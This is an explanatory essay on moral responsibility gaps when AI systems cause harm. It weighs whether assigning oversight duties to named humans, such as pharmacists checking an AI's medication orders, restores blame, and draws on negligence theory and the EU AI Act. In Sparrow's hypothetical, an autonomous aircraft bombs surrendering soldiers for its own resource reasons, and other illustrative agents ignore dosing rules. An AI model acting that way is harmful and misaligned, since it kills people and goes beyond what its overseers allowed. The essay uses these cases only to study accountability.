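# Blaming overseers for breached duties when AI systems cause harm

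## The missing culprit and the proposal to assign duties in advance

A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no one seems morally responsible for it. Typical examples are a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian and a diagnostic program that reports cancer in a healthy patient. The people who built or used the system did not intend the harm, may not have foreseen it and could not have prevented it at the moment it happened. The machine does not seem to be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

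One reply is for institutions to give named people an oversight duty, meaning a duty to monitor, check or stop an AI system, before anything goes wrong. If an overseer neglects this duty and the system then does harm, the overseer is at fault. Whether this fault accounts for the blame that seemed to be missing depends on why it was missing.

### Control and knowledge

Being morally responsible for something takes more than causing it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. Few people would condemn her for causing the deaths if she stumbled because of a fly in her eye, but she is a proper candidate for punishment if she dropped the tube on purpose.

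Two conditions account for most of the difference between such cases. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what they had the power to influence. Under the knowledge condition, they are responsible only if they knew the relevant facts or should have known them. The idea of control dates back at least to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under coercion or force of circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* interprets both excuses as cases where people could not control what they did. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand call it a common assumption that nobody can be responsible for things beyond their control, but add that one can ask what type of control each type of responsibility requires.

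*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which gave the philosophical debate about machines its name, relies on both conditions. Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. For ordinary machines, this gives a workable division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a candle in normal use is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because users don't expect candles to explode.

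Learning machines disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own video images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias also imagines an adaptive lift that keeps an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own parameters in use.

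The examples rest on a claim about engineering. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only infer what it has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces their control further when the system keeps learning in use, because making errors is then part of how it works. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them.

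He considers the reply that makers at least know how often their machines fail, but rejects it because a statistic about how many lifts run close to their optimum doesn't guarantee against an error. This seems too quick, since people often deserve blame for harms that they knew only to be possible. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that she could have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist when she has one. She has no control at the moment of the crash, but the chapter still holds her responsible because she knew of the danger, could weigh it and chose to drive. The same reasoning applies to someone who deploys an autonomous car or weapon, since the kinds of accident it may cause are foreseeable even when the particular accident is not.

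If that is right, a lack of control at the time of the harm does not by itself create a responsibility gap. Whether there is a gap depends largely on how precisely a person must be able to foresee what happens. Matthias requires foresight of something close to the particular error, while the chapter requires foresight only of the type of error. Under the chapter's account, a gap may still remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but ignorance does not excuse a person who had a duty to know, such as a driver who runs a red light unaware that the rules forbid it.

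*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a related argument about war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers each possible defendant in turn.

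Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and he compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into action, as one does when firing artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow grants that this comparison works if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But he thinks that once the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be held responsible for decisions he did not make.

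The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow holds that an agent can be responsible only if it can be punished, and can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that moves other people. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do. Because he also believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons.

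Neither Sparrow's argument nor Matthias's covers people who were at fault in their own work, such as negligent programmers. Matthias allows, for example, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The proposal to assign oversight duties is meant to widen this exception by creating more work in which a person can be at fault.

Matthias and Sparrow both considered putting a human in charge of checking the machine, and both doubted the idea. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but engineers had developed the program for places without an expert, and nobody would need the program where an expert was available. He adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast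 to follow. Sparrow accepts that a rule requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He expects the rule not to last, because combat will become too fast for human reactions and an enemy can attack the communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to tell friend from foe.

Matthias's reply about the biopsy program works when a machine stands in for absent experts, but it does not apply to a workplace that already employs the experts and adds a machine to help them.

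### Danaher's retribution gap

Victims may be compensated even when nobody is to blame. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) distinguishes two gaps that earlier writers had treated as one. A compensation gap arises when a victim can find no one who owes her damages. Civil law often requires a claimant to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard when the behaviour resulted from machine learning. Lawmakers can get round this by imposing strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it could have foreseen the harm, by making one party liable for another's acts, or by setting up an insurance fund.

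None of this helps with punishment, at least for a retributivist, who believes that people should suffer punishment because they deserve it and in proportion to their wrongdoing. An insurer can pay for an injury it did not cause. It cannot deserve a prison sentence for one. Danaher's name for the resulting shortfall is the retribution gap, and he argues for it in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to blame and punish that agent or someone responsible for it, and many moral and legal philosophers think this is the right response.
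2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more such outcomes.
3. People will therefore look to blame the robots, or associated people such as manufacturers and programmers.
4. Neither the robots nor those people will be appropriate subjects of retributive blame.
5. If people are looking for an appropriate subject and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore produce a retribution gap.

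Danaher draws on psychology to support the claim that people want retribution. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley indicates that people fit punishments to the wrongdoing and to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they care more about deterrence. The prediction that robots will do more harm needs less support. Danaher points out that robots can be safer than humans at each task and still cause more harm in total, because they take on more tasks.

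Danaher's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody suitable will be available to blame. He thinks robots probably lack the mental states that culpability requires. He also thinks programmers neither intend nor recklessly risk behaviour that emerges from learning in ways they did not expect, and that any blame they do deserve may be too slight for the gravity of the harm. He rejects the view that building any autonomous machine is reckless, since nobody treats the makers of other useful devices that way. He claims only that finding a culprit will get harder as machines become more autonomous, and he accepts that blaming a manufacturer or programmer may be right in some cases.

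A retributivist might answer that this is not a gap, because no one who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher concedes the point but argues that the trouble is that people want punishment that no one deserves. An unsatisfied public may settle on a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. He also sees an opportunity for critics of retribution, who could offer other ways of responding to harm.

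One can therefore accept Danaher's argument as psychology and still doubt that anything is missing morally. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can attribute and how much our robust intuitions require, and he denies that a frustrated wish to punish is enough to create one. Someone whose house is destroyed by a storm may want a culprit, but there is no gap if everyone made all reasonable efforts to limit the damage. On his definition, a gap can also remain when someone is to blame, if the blame is less than the case seems to call for. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, finds the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, one for difficulty in identifying who is to blame and one for control that is wrongly distributed.

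### Duties before the harm, blame after it

The word "responsible" also has a use that involves no blame. Danaher follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in treating responsibility as several different relations, and the most important distinction for oversight is between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. Someone has backward-looking responsibility when they can be called to account, blamed or punished for something that has happened, as when people hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck.

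A person can have a duty without being to blame for anything, as a doctor does on days when nothing goes wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous AI does not remove such duties, and that if anything its developers must think harder about possible harms than other designers do. The chapter also holds that someone whose role includes keeping a laboratory safe is a candidate for disapproval or punishment if she does not do it adequately. The proposal relies on this link between duty and blame. Since an institution cannot make people culpable by decree, it would instead assign them duties in advance, which would make them candidates for blame if they breached those duties.

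Danaher discusses a similar idea, in which senior managers would take responsibility for whatever their company's robots did after release, as military commanders do for their troops. He grants that managers become more appropriate targets of blame if the norms are "clearly announced in advance". But he sees a dilemma, because a strict rule may punish people who do not deserve it and a relaxed one may again leave nobody to blame. An oversight duty is narrower than command responsibility, since the overseer answers only for how well she watched the machine and not for everything it does.

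How much blame a breach deserves depends on the grade of fault, and lawyers and philosophers commonly distinguish four grades. In an invented example that later sections also use, an AI system clears a hospital group's 10 million medication orders a year. Named pharmacists must check each order before the hospital dispenses the drug.

Suppose the system clears a dangerous dose and a pharmacist approves it. If she wanted to harm the patient, she acted with intention. If she suspected the dose was wrong but approved it anyway to finish her shift on time, she was reckless, meaning that she consciously took an unjustified risk. If she looked at the order but missed a figure that a careful colleague would have caught, she was negligent, meaning that she fell short of the care a reasonable person would take, without noticing the risk. If she approved a whole day's orders without opening them, and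 it never occurred to her that one might be wrong, she was grossly negligent, meaning that she fell severely short of that care. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires at least gross negligence, so ordinary negligence does not qualify.

The example raises three questions about the proposal. If the pharmacist breached her duty, does that make her the culprit whom Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher could not find? If she and everyone else fulfilled their duties and the patient still died, does anyone have anything to answer for? And if her breach was minor but killed the patient, is the blame she deserves proportionate to the harm?

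## The case that a breached duty restores blame

The pharmacist who approves a dangerous dose did not choose it and may not have known it was wrong. The argument for blaming her anyway starts from what her job was. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), the legal philosopher Duff writes that people's forward-looking responsibilities help determine their backward-looking ones. In his example, a parent has to answer for a child's truancy only because it was up to the parent to get the child to school. A neighbour who saw the child in the park that morning might also have been able to do something, but nobody would hold her responsible for the absence.

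Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, find a stronger principle in Duff's later work. On their reading, backward-looking responsibility depends on forward-looking responsibility and extends no further than it does. If that is right, Matthias should have asked whose job it was to guard against the Mars rover driving into a hole, and whether that person did it, instead of looking for someone who controlled the rover.

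### What the overseer has to control and know

An oversight duty changes what a person must control to deserve blame. The pharmacist cannot control which doses the system clears, just as the rover's operator could not control where it drove, but she can control whether she opens the order, compares the dose with the patient's weight and stops the order if they do not match. Baum and colleagues point out that a theory requiring control over each of a machine's actions would create a responsibility gap by definition, since people hand work to such machines so that they no longer have to control each action.

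The duty also changes what she must know to be blamed. She needs to know only that the system sometimes clears dangerous doses, and the hospital told her that by giving her the job of checking them. She does not need to understand how the system arrived at the dose or to suspect this particular order. The proposal therefore keeps the control and knowledge conditions, but applies them to something a person can control and know.

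Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) reason similarly about safety engineers in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*. They argue that as long as a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, the person whose role is to analyse it ought to understand it. They are less confident about systems that learn, and think a responsibility gap remains if engineers and users all provide exemplary training data and the system still does something inexplicable.

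The overseer can therefore be to blame for her lapse, but to make her the missing culprit, the argument also has to connect the lapse to the death. Duff holds that a person who causes harm through negligence is responsible for the harm itself, not merely for her carelessness or the risk she created. The death also depended on things outside the pharmacist's control, such as the system's error and the patient's frailty. That would excuse her from blame for the death only if people controlled nothing except what depends wholly on them, an assumption Duff rejects. Someone who pulls off a difficult fraud may have needed luck and a gullible victim, yet people condemn her for the fraud and not just for attempting it. The assumption would also rule out blaming a careless driver for running someone over, so it cannot show that AI systems create a special problem.

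Philosophers call blame derivative when it rests on an earlier fault that led to the harm, and they call the search for that fault tracing. The driver with epilepsy deserves derivative blame, as does a drunk driver who can no longer brake in time. Duff's later article *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives an example closer to AI oversight, in which a car's steering fails and the car hits a neighbour's parked car. The driver has an excuse if he maintained his car conscientiously. If he did not check it regularly, the neighbour can accept that the driver could not have avoided the collision at the time and still blame him for neglecting the maintenance.

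### Five conditions

Having a role is not enough to make someone blameworthy, because an AI system can do harm even when everyone with a role did nothing wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) criticises UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for implying that a role is enough, since it holds that responsibility for an AI system's decisions should "always" be attributable to people according to their role.

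The same paper lists what a claimant must show to win a negligence case in common law countries: a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Moral blame for the harm also requires that the breach was the person's fault and that the harm is related to the reason for the duty. The table shows how much blame the pharmacist deserves when each of the five conditions fails.

| What must hold | A case in which it fails | Blame left for the pharmacist |
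|---|---|---|
| She had a duty to check the order | The rota gives night orders to nobody, and she goes home | None, though the manager who wrote the rota may deserve some |
| She breached the duty | She checks with care, but the ward recorded the wrong weight and the dose looks right | None, though someone on the ward may deserve some |
| The breach was her fault | A new medicine makes her drowsy without warning, and she misses the figure | None |
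| Proper oversight would have prevented the harm | She approves the order unopened, and the patient dies of an allergy that no record mentions | Blame for skipping the check, but none for the death |
| The harm was of the type the duty guards against | She approves the order unopened, so the drug leaves early and the porter carrying it knocks over a visitor | Blame for skipping the check, but none for the visitor's injury |

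If all five conditions hold, she is to blame for the patient's death. If only the fourth or fifth fails, she is just as much at fault, but she is not answerable for the harm in the same way. She is then like a colleague who skipped the same checks on a day when every dose happened to be safe.

A written duty does not always satisfy the first condition. Porter and colleagues say that assigning a duty is fair only if it is clearly defined, suits the context, is not too demanding to meet and does not conflict with the person's other duties. They doubt, for example, that a person can safely take over an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds. Similarly, if a hospital requires its pharmacists to check every order carefully but sets a quota that leaves two seconds for each, they are not to blame for breaching that duty.

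The pharmacist may have breached her duty without fault because she had a justification, such as leaving her screen to resuscitate someone, or an excuse, such as the unexpected drowsiness. Tracing the breach to an earlier decision can defeat an excuse. If the medicine's label warned of drowsiness and she took it before her shift anyway, she was at fault for taking it. Some philosophers also doubt that overlooking a figure without realizing it is ever a fault in the sense that blame requires. If they are right, the fault condition would not be met in many ordinary cases of negligence.

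Even careful people miss things, so it can be hard to say whether proper oversight would have prevented a harm. Suppose a careful pharmacist catches eight out of ten dangerous doses of a certain kind. If a pharmacist approves one without checking it properly, nobody can be certain that a proper check would have caught it. Requiring certainty would excuse nearly every overseer, so the condition should require only that a proper check would probably have prevented the harm. Under this standard, the pharmacist will sometimes take the blame for a death that a proper check would not have prevented.

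Shared duties raise a different problem. If the hospital's software blocks an order only when two pharmacists object, and both approve an order for a lethal dose without opening it, each can truthfully claim that her objection alone would have changed nothing. Porter and colleagues recommend a test of causation that avoids this result by counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A lethal dose and one pharmacist's approval are enough to let the drug through, and the dose alone is not, so each approval counts as a cause. The fourth condition should therefore depend on what would have happened if everyone with the duty had carried it out.

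The types of harm a duty covers depend on how the institution words it. If the system clears a normal dose of the wrong drug, a pharmacist whose job was to check doses can reply that this was not her responsibility, but one whose job was to protect patients from unsafe orders cannot. This gives institutions a reason to write duties broadly, so that overseers take the blame for whatever goes wrong. Porter and colleagues warn that vague duties make it easier to scapegoat a person for not doing something she did not know she had to do, and also easier for her to evade what she did have to do.

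### Blameless harm and indirect blame

The pharmacist is only one of the people who might be at fault. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that no responsibility gaps remain once we consider everyone who might be at fault. In their view, a harm is either nobody's fault or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks restated and extended the argument in *Artificial agents* (2024).

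They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They think this definition contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible. This argument works against their definition but not against every other one. Da Silva's, for instance, depends on what robust intuitions require, and an intuition can require something impossible.

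Their advice about where to look for blame after a harm is more useful. They first check whether the people involved have a justification or an excuse, or lack moral agency, as young children do. If so, there may be no blame to assign. But an excuse can lead back to an earlier fault, possibly someone else's. If a saboteur damages a car's brakes, the driver has an excuse for the crash, but the saboteur does not.

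Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to a factory where a machine breaks down and injures a worker after safety officers and managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, because the safety measures were not their job, but the safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operator, but negligent engineers may likewise be indirectly to blame for an accident. Anyone who tries to exploit an apparent gap in blame by deliberately having a machine do something wrong is also indirectly to blame for having set it up.

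Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also answer Sparrow, who pointed out that a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. They think the comparison misleads people into expecting the same amount of blame when a machine does it. A machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and nobody is troubled that young children are not blameworthy. But the comparison with children helps the case for oversight duties more than the case for blameless harm, because when a small child does something terrible, people usually want to know who was supposed to be watching.

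Indirect blame requires a breached duty. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose that those who design, build and regulate an artificial agent have a duty to ensure that it poses no more risk than is morally acceptable. They contrast the drunk driver, who exposes others to excessive risk, with a sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. Because the sober driver is not to blame, they infer that the risk was acceptable.

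That inference seems too quick. Suppose the pharmacy system kills 50 patients because of a defect that no available test could have found. Nobody is to blame, but it would be strange to call the risk acceptable when no patient who knew about it would have accepted it. The example is consistent with the claim that every harm is either blameless or indirectly someone's fault, since these deaths were blameless.

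However, we can't infer from that claim alone how many harms fall on each side, and assigning duties can shift the balance. If no one at a hospital has to check the system's orders, a lethal dose may look like an accident, but if a named pharmacist has to check them, the same death may be her fault. A hospital cannot escape blame by leaving the duty unassigned, because its managers may breach a duty of their own by running a dangerous system without any checks.

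### Overseeing an agent

A pharmacist can check orders one at a time, but this is impractical with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without asking for approval. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every action, but she might discover problems too late if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards. For example, the agent might have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, yet by the end of the week have turned away mostly students who needed her supervision.

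They conclude that she must do much of her oversight before the agent acts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it and when it must hand a decision back to a human. She then inspects what it did and revises these instructions. If harm occurs, her blame depends on whether her instructions were adequate to her role and whether she inspected the agent's actions and revised the instructions as carefully as the risks required, not on whether she foresaw the particular message that caused the harm.

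Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of situation in which an agent may cause harm. To apply them to the pharmacy, suppose the hospital group replaces its system with an agent that sets doses itself, and a chief pharmacist writes the agent's instructions.

In a case of negligent oversight, the overseer might forget to tell the agent that patients with kidney failure need lower doses of some drugs, or never read the records that show it overdosing these patients. She is then at fault in the ordinary way and open to blame. Baum and colleagues hold that she does not fulfil her duty by writing instructions and keeping logs merely as a formality.

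In an architectural failure, she does her part but the technology fails. The software may be unable to represent her rule about kidney failure, or the agent may ignore it. Baum and colleagues make the provider answerable in such cases. They also grant that such a failure may look like an ordinary malfunction with no clear fault behind it. An answerable provider is therefore blameworthy only if it breached a duty of its own, for instance by selling the agent without testing whether it followed instructions.

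Harm can also occur when the chief pharmacist gave reasonable instructions and inspected conscientiously, and the software worked as it should. A patient might die from a drug interaction that no earlier case had revealed. Baum and colleagues hold that the pharmacist still owes an explanation but does not deserve blame.

The remaining case involves several agents, or several people who share the oversight. Baum and colleagues leave it for later work, and they say their account also needs development before it covers institutional overseers. This is a serious limitation because many real deployments are like this. A hospital group, for example, has managers, named pharmacists on different shifts and perhaps several software suppliers, and a single death may involve all of them.

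They do make one point that helps with such cases. Holding one person more responsible does not make the others less responsible. The chief pharmacist and the provider can each be fully responsible for the same death, and the same seems true of blame. If she never read the records and the provider never tested the agent, neither can use the other's negligence as an excuse.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

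The European Union's AI Act makes part of this proposal law for systems it classes as high-risk. Baum and colleagues describe how the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the pharmacy system counts as high-risk, the software company is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. How much oversight the provider must enable depends on the system's risks, how autonomous it is and the context in which it is used.

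Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint human overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also take measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the provider's instructions. Baum and colleagues think that writing an agent's instructions could be part of the deployer's duties under this article. They leave open whether writing them might count as a substantial modification of the system, which under Article 25 would make the deployer a provider, with a provider's duties.

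These duties do not apply yet. An amending law delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the Act, providers and deployers can be fined for breaching these duties, but an employee who oversees the system badly cannot. Suppose the hospital group appoints a trainee who cannot read a dosing chart, and he approves a lethal dose. The group has breached its duty under Article 26, and he has an excuse that shifts blame to whoever appointed him. If the software hides the patient's weight from the person who checks the dose, the provider may have breached Article 14. But suppose a competent and well-supported pharmacist approves a whole day's orders without opening them. The hospital group may have met its duty to appoint a suitable person, and the Act does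 not penalise her. Her duty to check the orders comes from her job and her profession, so any punishment would have to come from her employer, her professional regulator or a criminal court.

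## Whether an unwitting lapse deserves retributive blame

A pharmacist who failed to notice a lethal dose may not deserve punishment, even if an employer, a regulator or a court has the power to impose it. Danaher sets the threshold for retributive blame at gross negligence. He expects readers to accept this threshold and does not argue for it.

If he is right, oversight duties close less of the retribution gap than they seemed to, because many overseers who breach their duty will do so through ordinary, unwitting negligence. A pharmacist who misses a figure when checking an order has done her job badly, and the hospital might fairly retrain or dismiss her. But she would not be the culprit an angry public wants to punish.

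One response could be to count more conduct as grossly negligent. Danaher rejects this for the makers of autonomous machines, partly because it would be unfair to punish them for machine behaviour that they could not reasonably have expected. Retributivists want people to get what they deserve and nothing more, so they cannot treat a small fault as a serious one because they need someone to punish.

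This counts equally against a hospital that declares every missed figure gross negligence. But an overseer, unlike a maker, cannot plead that she could not reasonably have expected the error, since the hospital appointed her because it expected such errors. She can plead only that she did not notice this one. Some philosophers think this is often a complete excuse, and their arguments also challenge blame for gross negligence.

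### The regress argument

Most people think that ignorance excuses only those who took enough care to find out. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed is culpable for not knowing where he was, and therefore for trespassing, if the boundary was well marked and he negligently failed to notice the signs, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them. He did not have to look up the property lines in the municipal office, because people only have to take the precautions that morality requires of someone in their position.

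Rosen adds that an expert making a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out. This would suit the proposal well, because giving someone a duty to check would raise the standard for what she has to find out.

However, the example leaves open why Ed is culpable for failing to notice the signs, given that he did not realize he was failing. Michael Zimmerman pressed this question in 1997, and Rosen took it up in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reconstructs their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

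1. If a person does wrong without realizing it, she is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is blameworthy for her ignorance only if it resulted from something else she did or failed to do, such as not reading a warning.
3. She is blameworthy for that earlier act or omission only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was blameworthy for not knowing.
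4. If she did not know, the same reasoning applies to this earlier ignorance, and so on back through her life.
5. The search can end in blame only if it reaches something she did while fully aware that, all things considered, she should not do it.
6. So every blameworthy act is either a knowing wrong or the result of one.

Suppose a pharmacist misses an overdose because she never took the course on children's doses. She skipped the course because she thought it was optional, and she thought so because she had skimmed an email. If she did not know that skimming the email was wrong, and no wrong she knowingly committed earlier led her to skim it, then tracing the harm back through these steps finds no one at fault, and she is not to blame for the overdose.

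Zimmerman thinks that unwitting wrongs rarely result from knowing ones, and Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell when they do. On either view, people would have to give up many of their ordinary judgements about blame. Zimmerman (2022) defends the same conclusion in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, which begins with a tragedy to which many people unwittingly contributed. Many people often contribute unwittingly to accidents with AI systems too.

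The argument also covers moral ignorance. Suppose a pharmacist knows that she is approving orders unopened but believes this is acceptable because everyone in her department does it. She has an excuse unless she is to blame for that belief. Rosen extends the argument to someone who knows that an act is morally wrong but thinks her own convenience matters more. In his view, she is ignorant of how much weight moral reasons deserve. A callous pharmacist might then have a better excuse than a conscientious one who gives in to temptation, which seems like a reason to doubt the argument.

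### How much an overseer must be aware of

Zimmerman requires the wrongdoer to be consciously thinking that her act is wrong. He argues that nobody can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that background beliefs can also be among a person's reasons. Someone may go to the park because she consciously thinks it is time for a break, but also because she believes, without thinking about it, that the park is pleasant and that her friends go there. Similarly, a pharmacist who thinks only about dinner while she approves unopened orders still knows that she should open them. If blame required her to be thinking about that duty, she could avoid blame by thinking about something else.

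Being aware of a risk may also be enough for blame. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless apply a similar idea to forgetting in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*. They trace a lapse back to a moment when the person was aware of doing something that increased her risk of forgetting, even if she did not think it was wrong all things considered.

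This version of tracing helps the proposal, because an institution can make its staff aware of the risk in advance. If the hospital tells its pharmacists that those who answer the phone halfway through checking an order often forget to finish, a pharmacist who answers it without leaving herself a note is knowingly taking a risk. Her later lapse is unwitting, but it can be traced to that choice. Without such a warning, she may not have knowingly taken any risk to which the lapse could be traced.

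Other critics accept that the overseer was unaware but ask why. William FitzPatrick imagines a businessman, Mr. Potter, who mistakes his ruthless practices for permissible ones. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is culpable if he could reasonably have been expected to learn better and failed to because of faults such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism. The same would hold for a pharmacist so sure of her own judgement that she dismisses every report of the system's errors. The philosopher Neil Levy replies that such people, given what they already believe, have no reason to question their views, so it is unreasonable to expect them to.

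Other philosophers think blame should depend on how much a person cares about others. On their view, the callous pharmacist is to blame because ignoring the patient's safety for her own convenience expresses contempt for his interests, whatever she believes about morality. This avoids the strangest consequence of the regress argument. But most of these philosophers still think people must know the relevant facts about what they are doing to be blameworthy, so their view gives no grounds for blaming a pharmacist who cares about her patients but overlooks a figure.

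### Lapses that nobody chose

A separate objection to blaming people for negligence comes from criminal law. In *What Does It Say About Me?*, Greenberg cites versions by J. W. C. Turner in 1936 and Jerome Hall in 1963. The objection is usually to making negligence a crime, but some writers extend it to claims for damages.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people are culpable only for risks they consciously and unjustifiably take. In their best-known example, a father runs a bath for his small child, then goes downstairs to greet dinner guests, meaning to return before the water gets deep. He becomes absorbed in the party and forgets, and the child drowns. When he leaves, he thinks the risk is tiny. Once he has forgotten the bath, nothing in his mind gives him a reason to go back. Alexander and Ferzan conclude that he is negligent but not culpable,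 since he could not choose to remember.

They also object to measuring him against a reasonable person. If this imaginary person has exactly the father's beliefs and thoughts, she will stay at the party too. If she knows all the facts, she will know whether the child is about to drown, and there will be no risk to assess. They see no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

An oversight duty partly answers this second objection. The hospital can specify that a pharmacist must open each order, compare the dose with the patient's weight and look up their kidney function. A reasonable pharmacist is then one who takes these steps, so nobody needs to invent her state of mind. But the duty does not answer the first objection, because a pharmacist who has forgotten a step still cannot choose to remember it.

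Matt King, in *The Problem with Negligence* (2009), likewise points out that negligent people lack conscious control over the harm they cause. Philosophers usually base blame on something morally significant about the person, such as a choice or ill will. If negligence involves neither, an account that still allows blame for it may look ad hoc. *Moral Responsibility and Negligence* instead treats negligence as evidence against the principle that responsibility requires control, and suggests that people are sometimes responsible because they were able to do otherwise.

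The legal theorist Heidi Hurd argues in *The Innocence of Negligence* that no existing argument shows inadvertent injury to be blameworthy, so lawyers should admit that negligence liability is a kind of strict liability. If she and the other sceptics are right, the pharmacist's breach might still help the patient's family obtain damages, but it would do nothing about the retribution gap. The proposal would then address only compensation, which Danaher already thought was the easier problem.

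An unwitting lapse might instead be a wrong that doesn't deserve blame. According to a review in Jotwell, Nico Cornell's essay *Looking and Seeing* questions whether negligence has to involve culpability to be a moral wrong. If it doesn't, the pharmacist may have wronged her patient, and owe his family an apology, without deserving to suffer for it.

### What the overseer could have done

H. L. A. Hart answered Turner in a 1961 essay. Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* begins with Hart's example of a workman who is mending a roof and throws building materials into a busy street without looking to see whether anyone is below. The workman may say that he just didn't think, but Hart replies that this is no excuse if he could have thought. On Hart's view, a person can deserve punishment without having chosen to do harm, as long as they had the normal capacities to do what the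 law required and a fair opportunity to use them.

Hart therefore asks whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this particular person could have taken them. The second question protects people who cannot meet the ordinary standard. A pharmacist whose eyesight has begun to fail without her realizing it has not had a fair opportunity to catch a misplaced decimal point, even if her colleagues would easily have seen it.

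Hart's account gives a reason to doubt Danaher's threshold. For Hart, negligence is gross when even someone with poor abilities could easily have taken the precaution. Opening an order before approving it is such a precaution. The simpler the step, the more confident we can be that the pharmacist was able to take it, and the worse it is that she did not. But if ability and opportunity make a lapse punishable, an ordinarily negligent pharmacist who had both can also deserve some punishment, though perhaps less. Danaher's threshold would then only separate greater fault from lesser fault.

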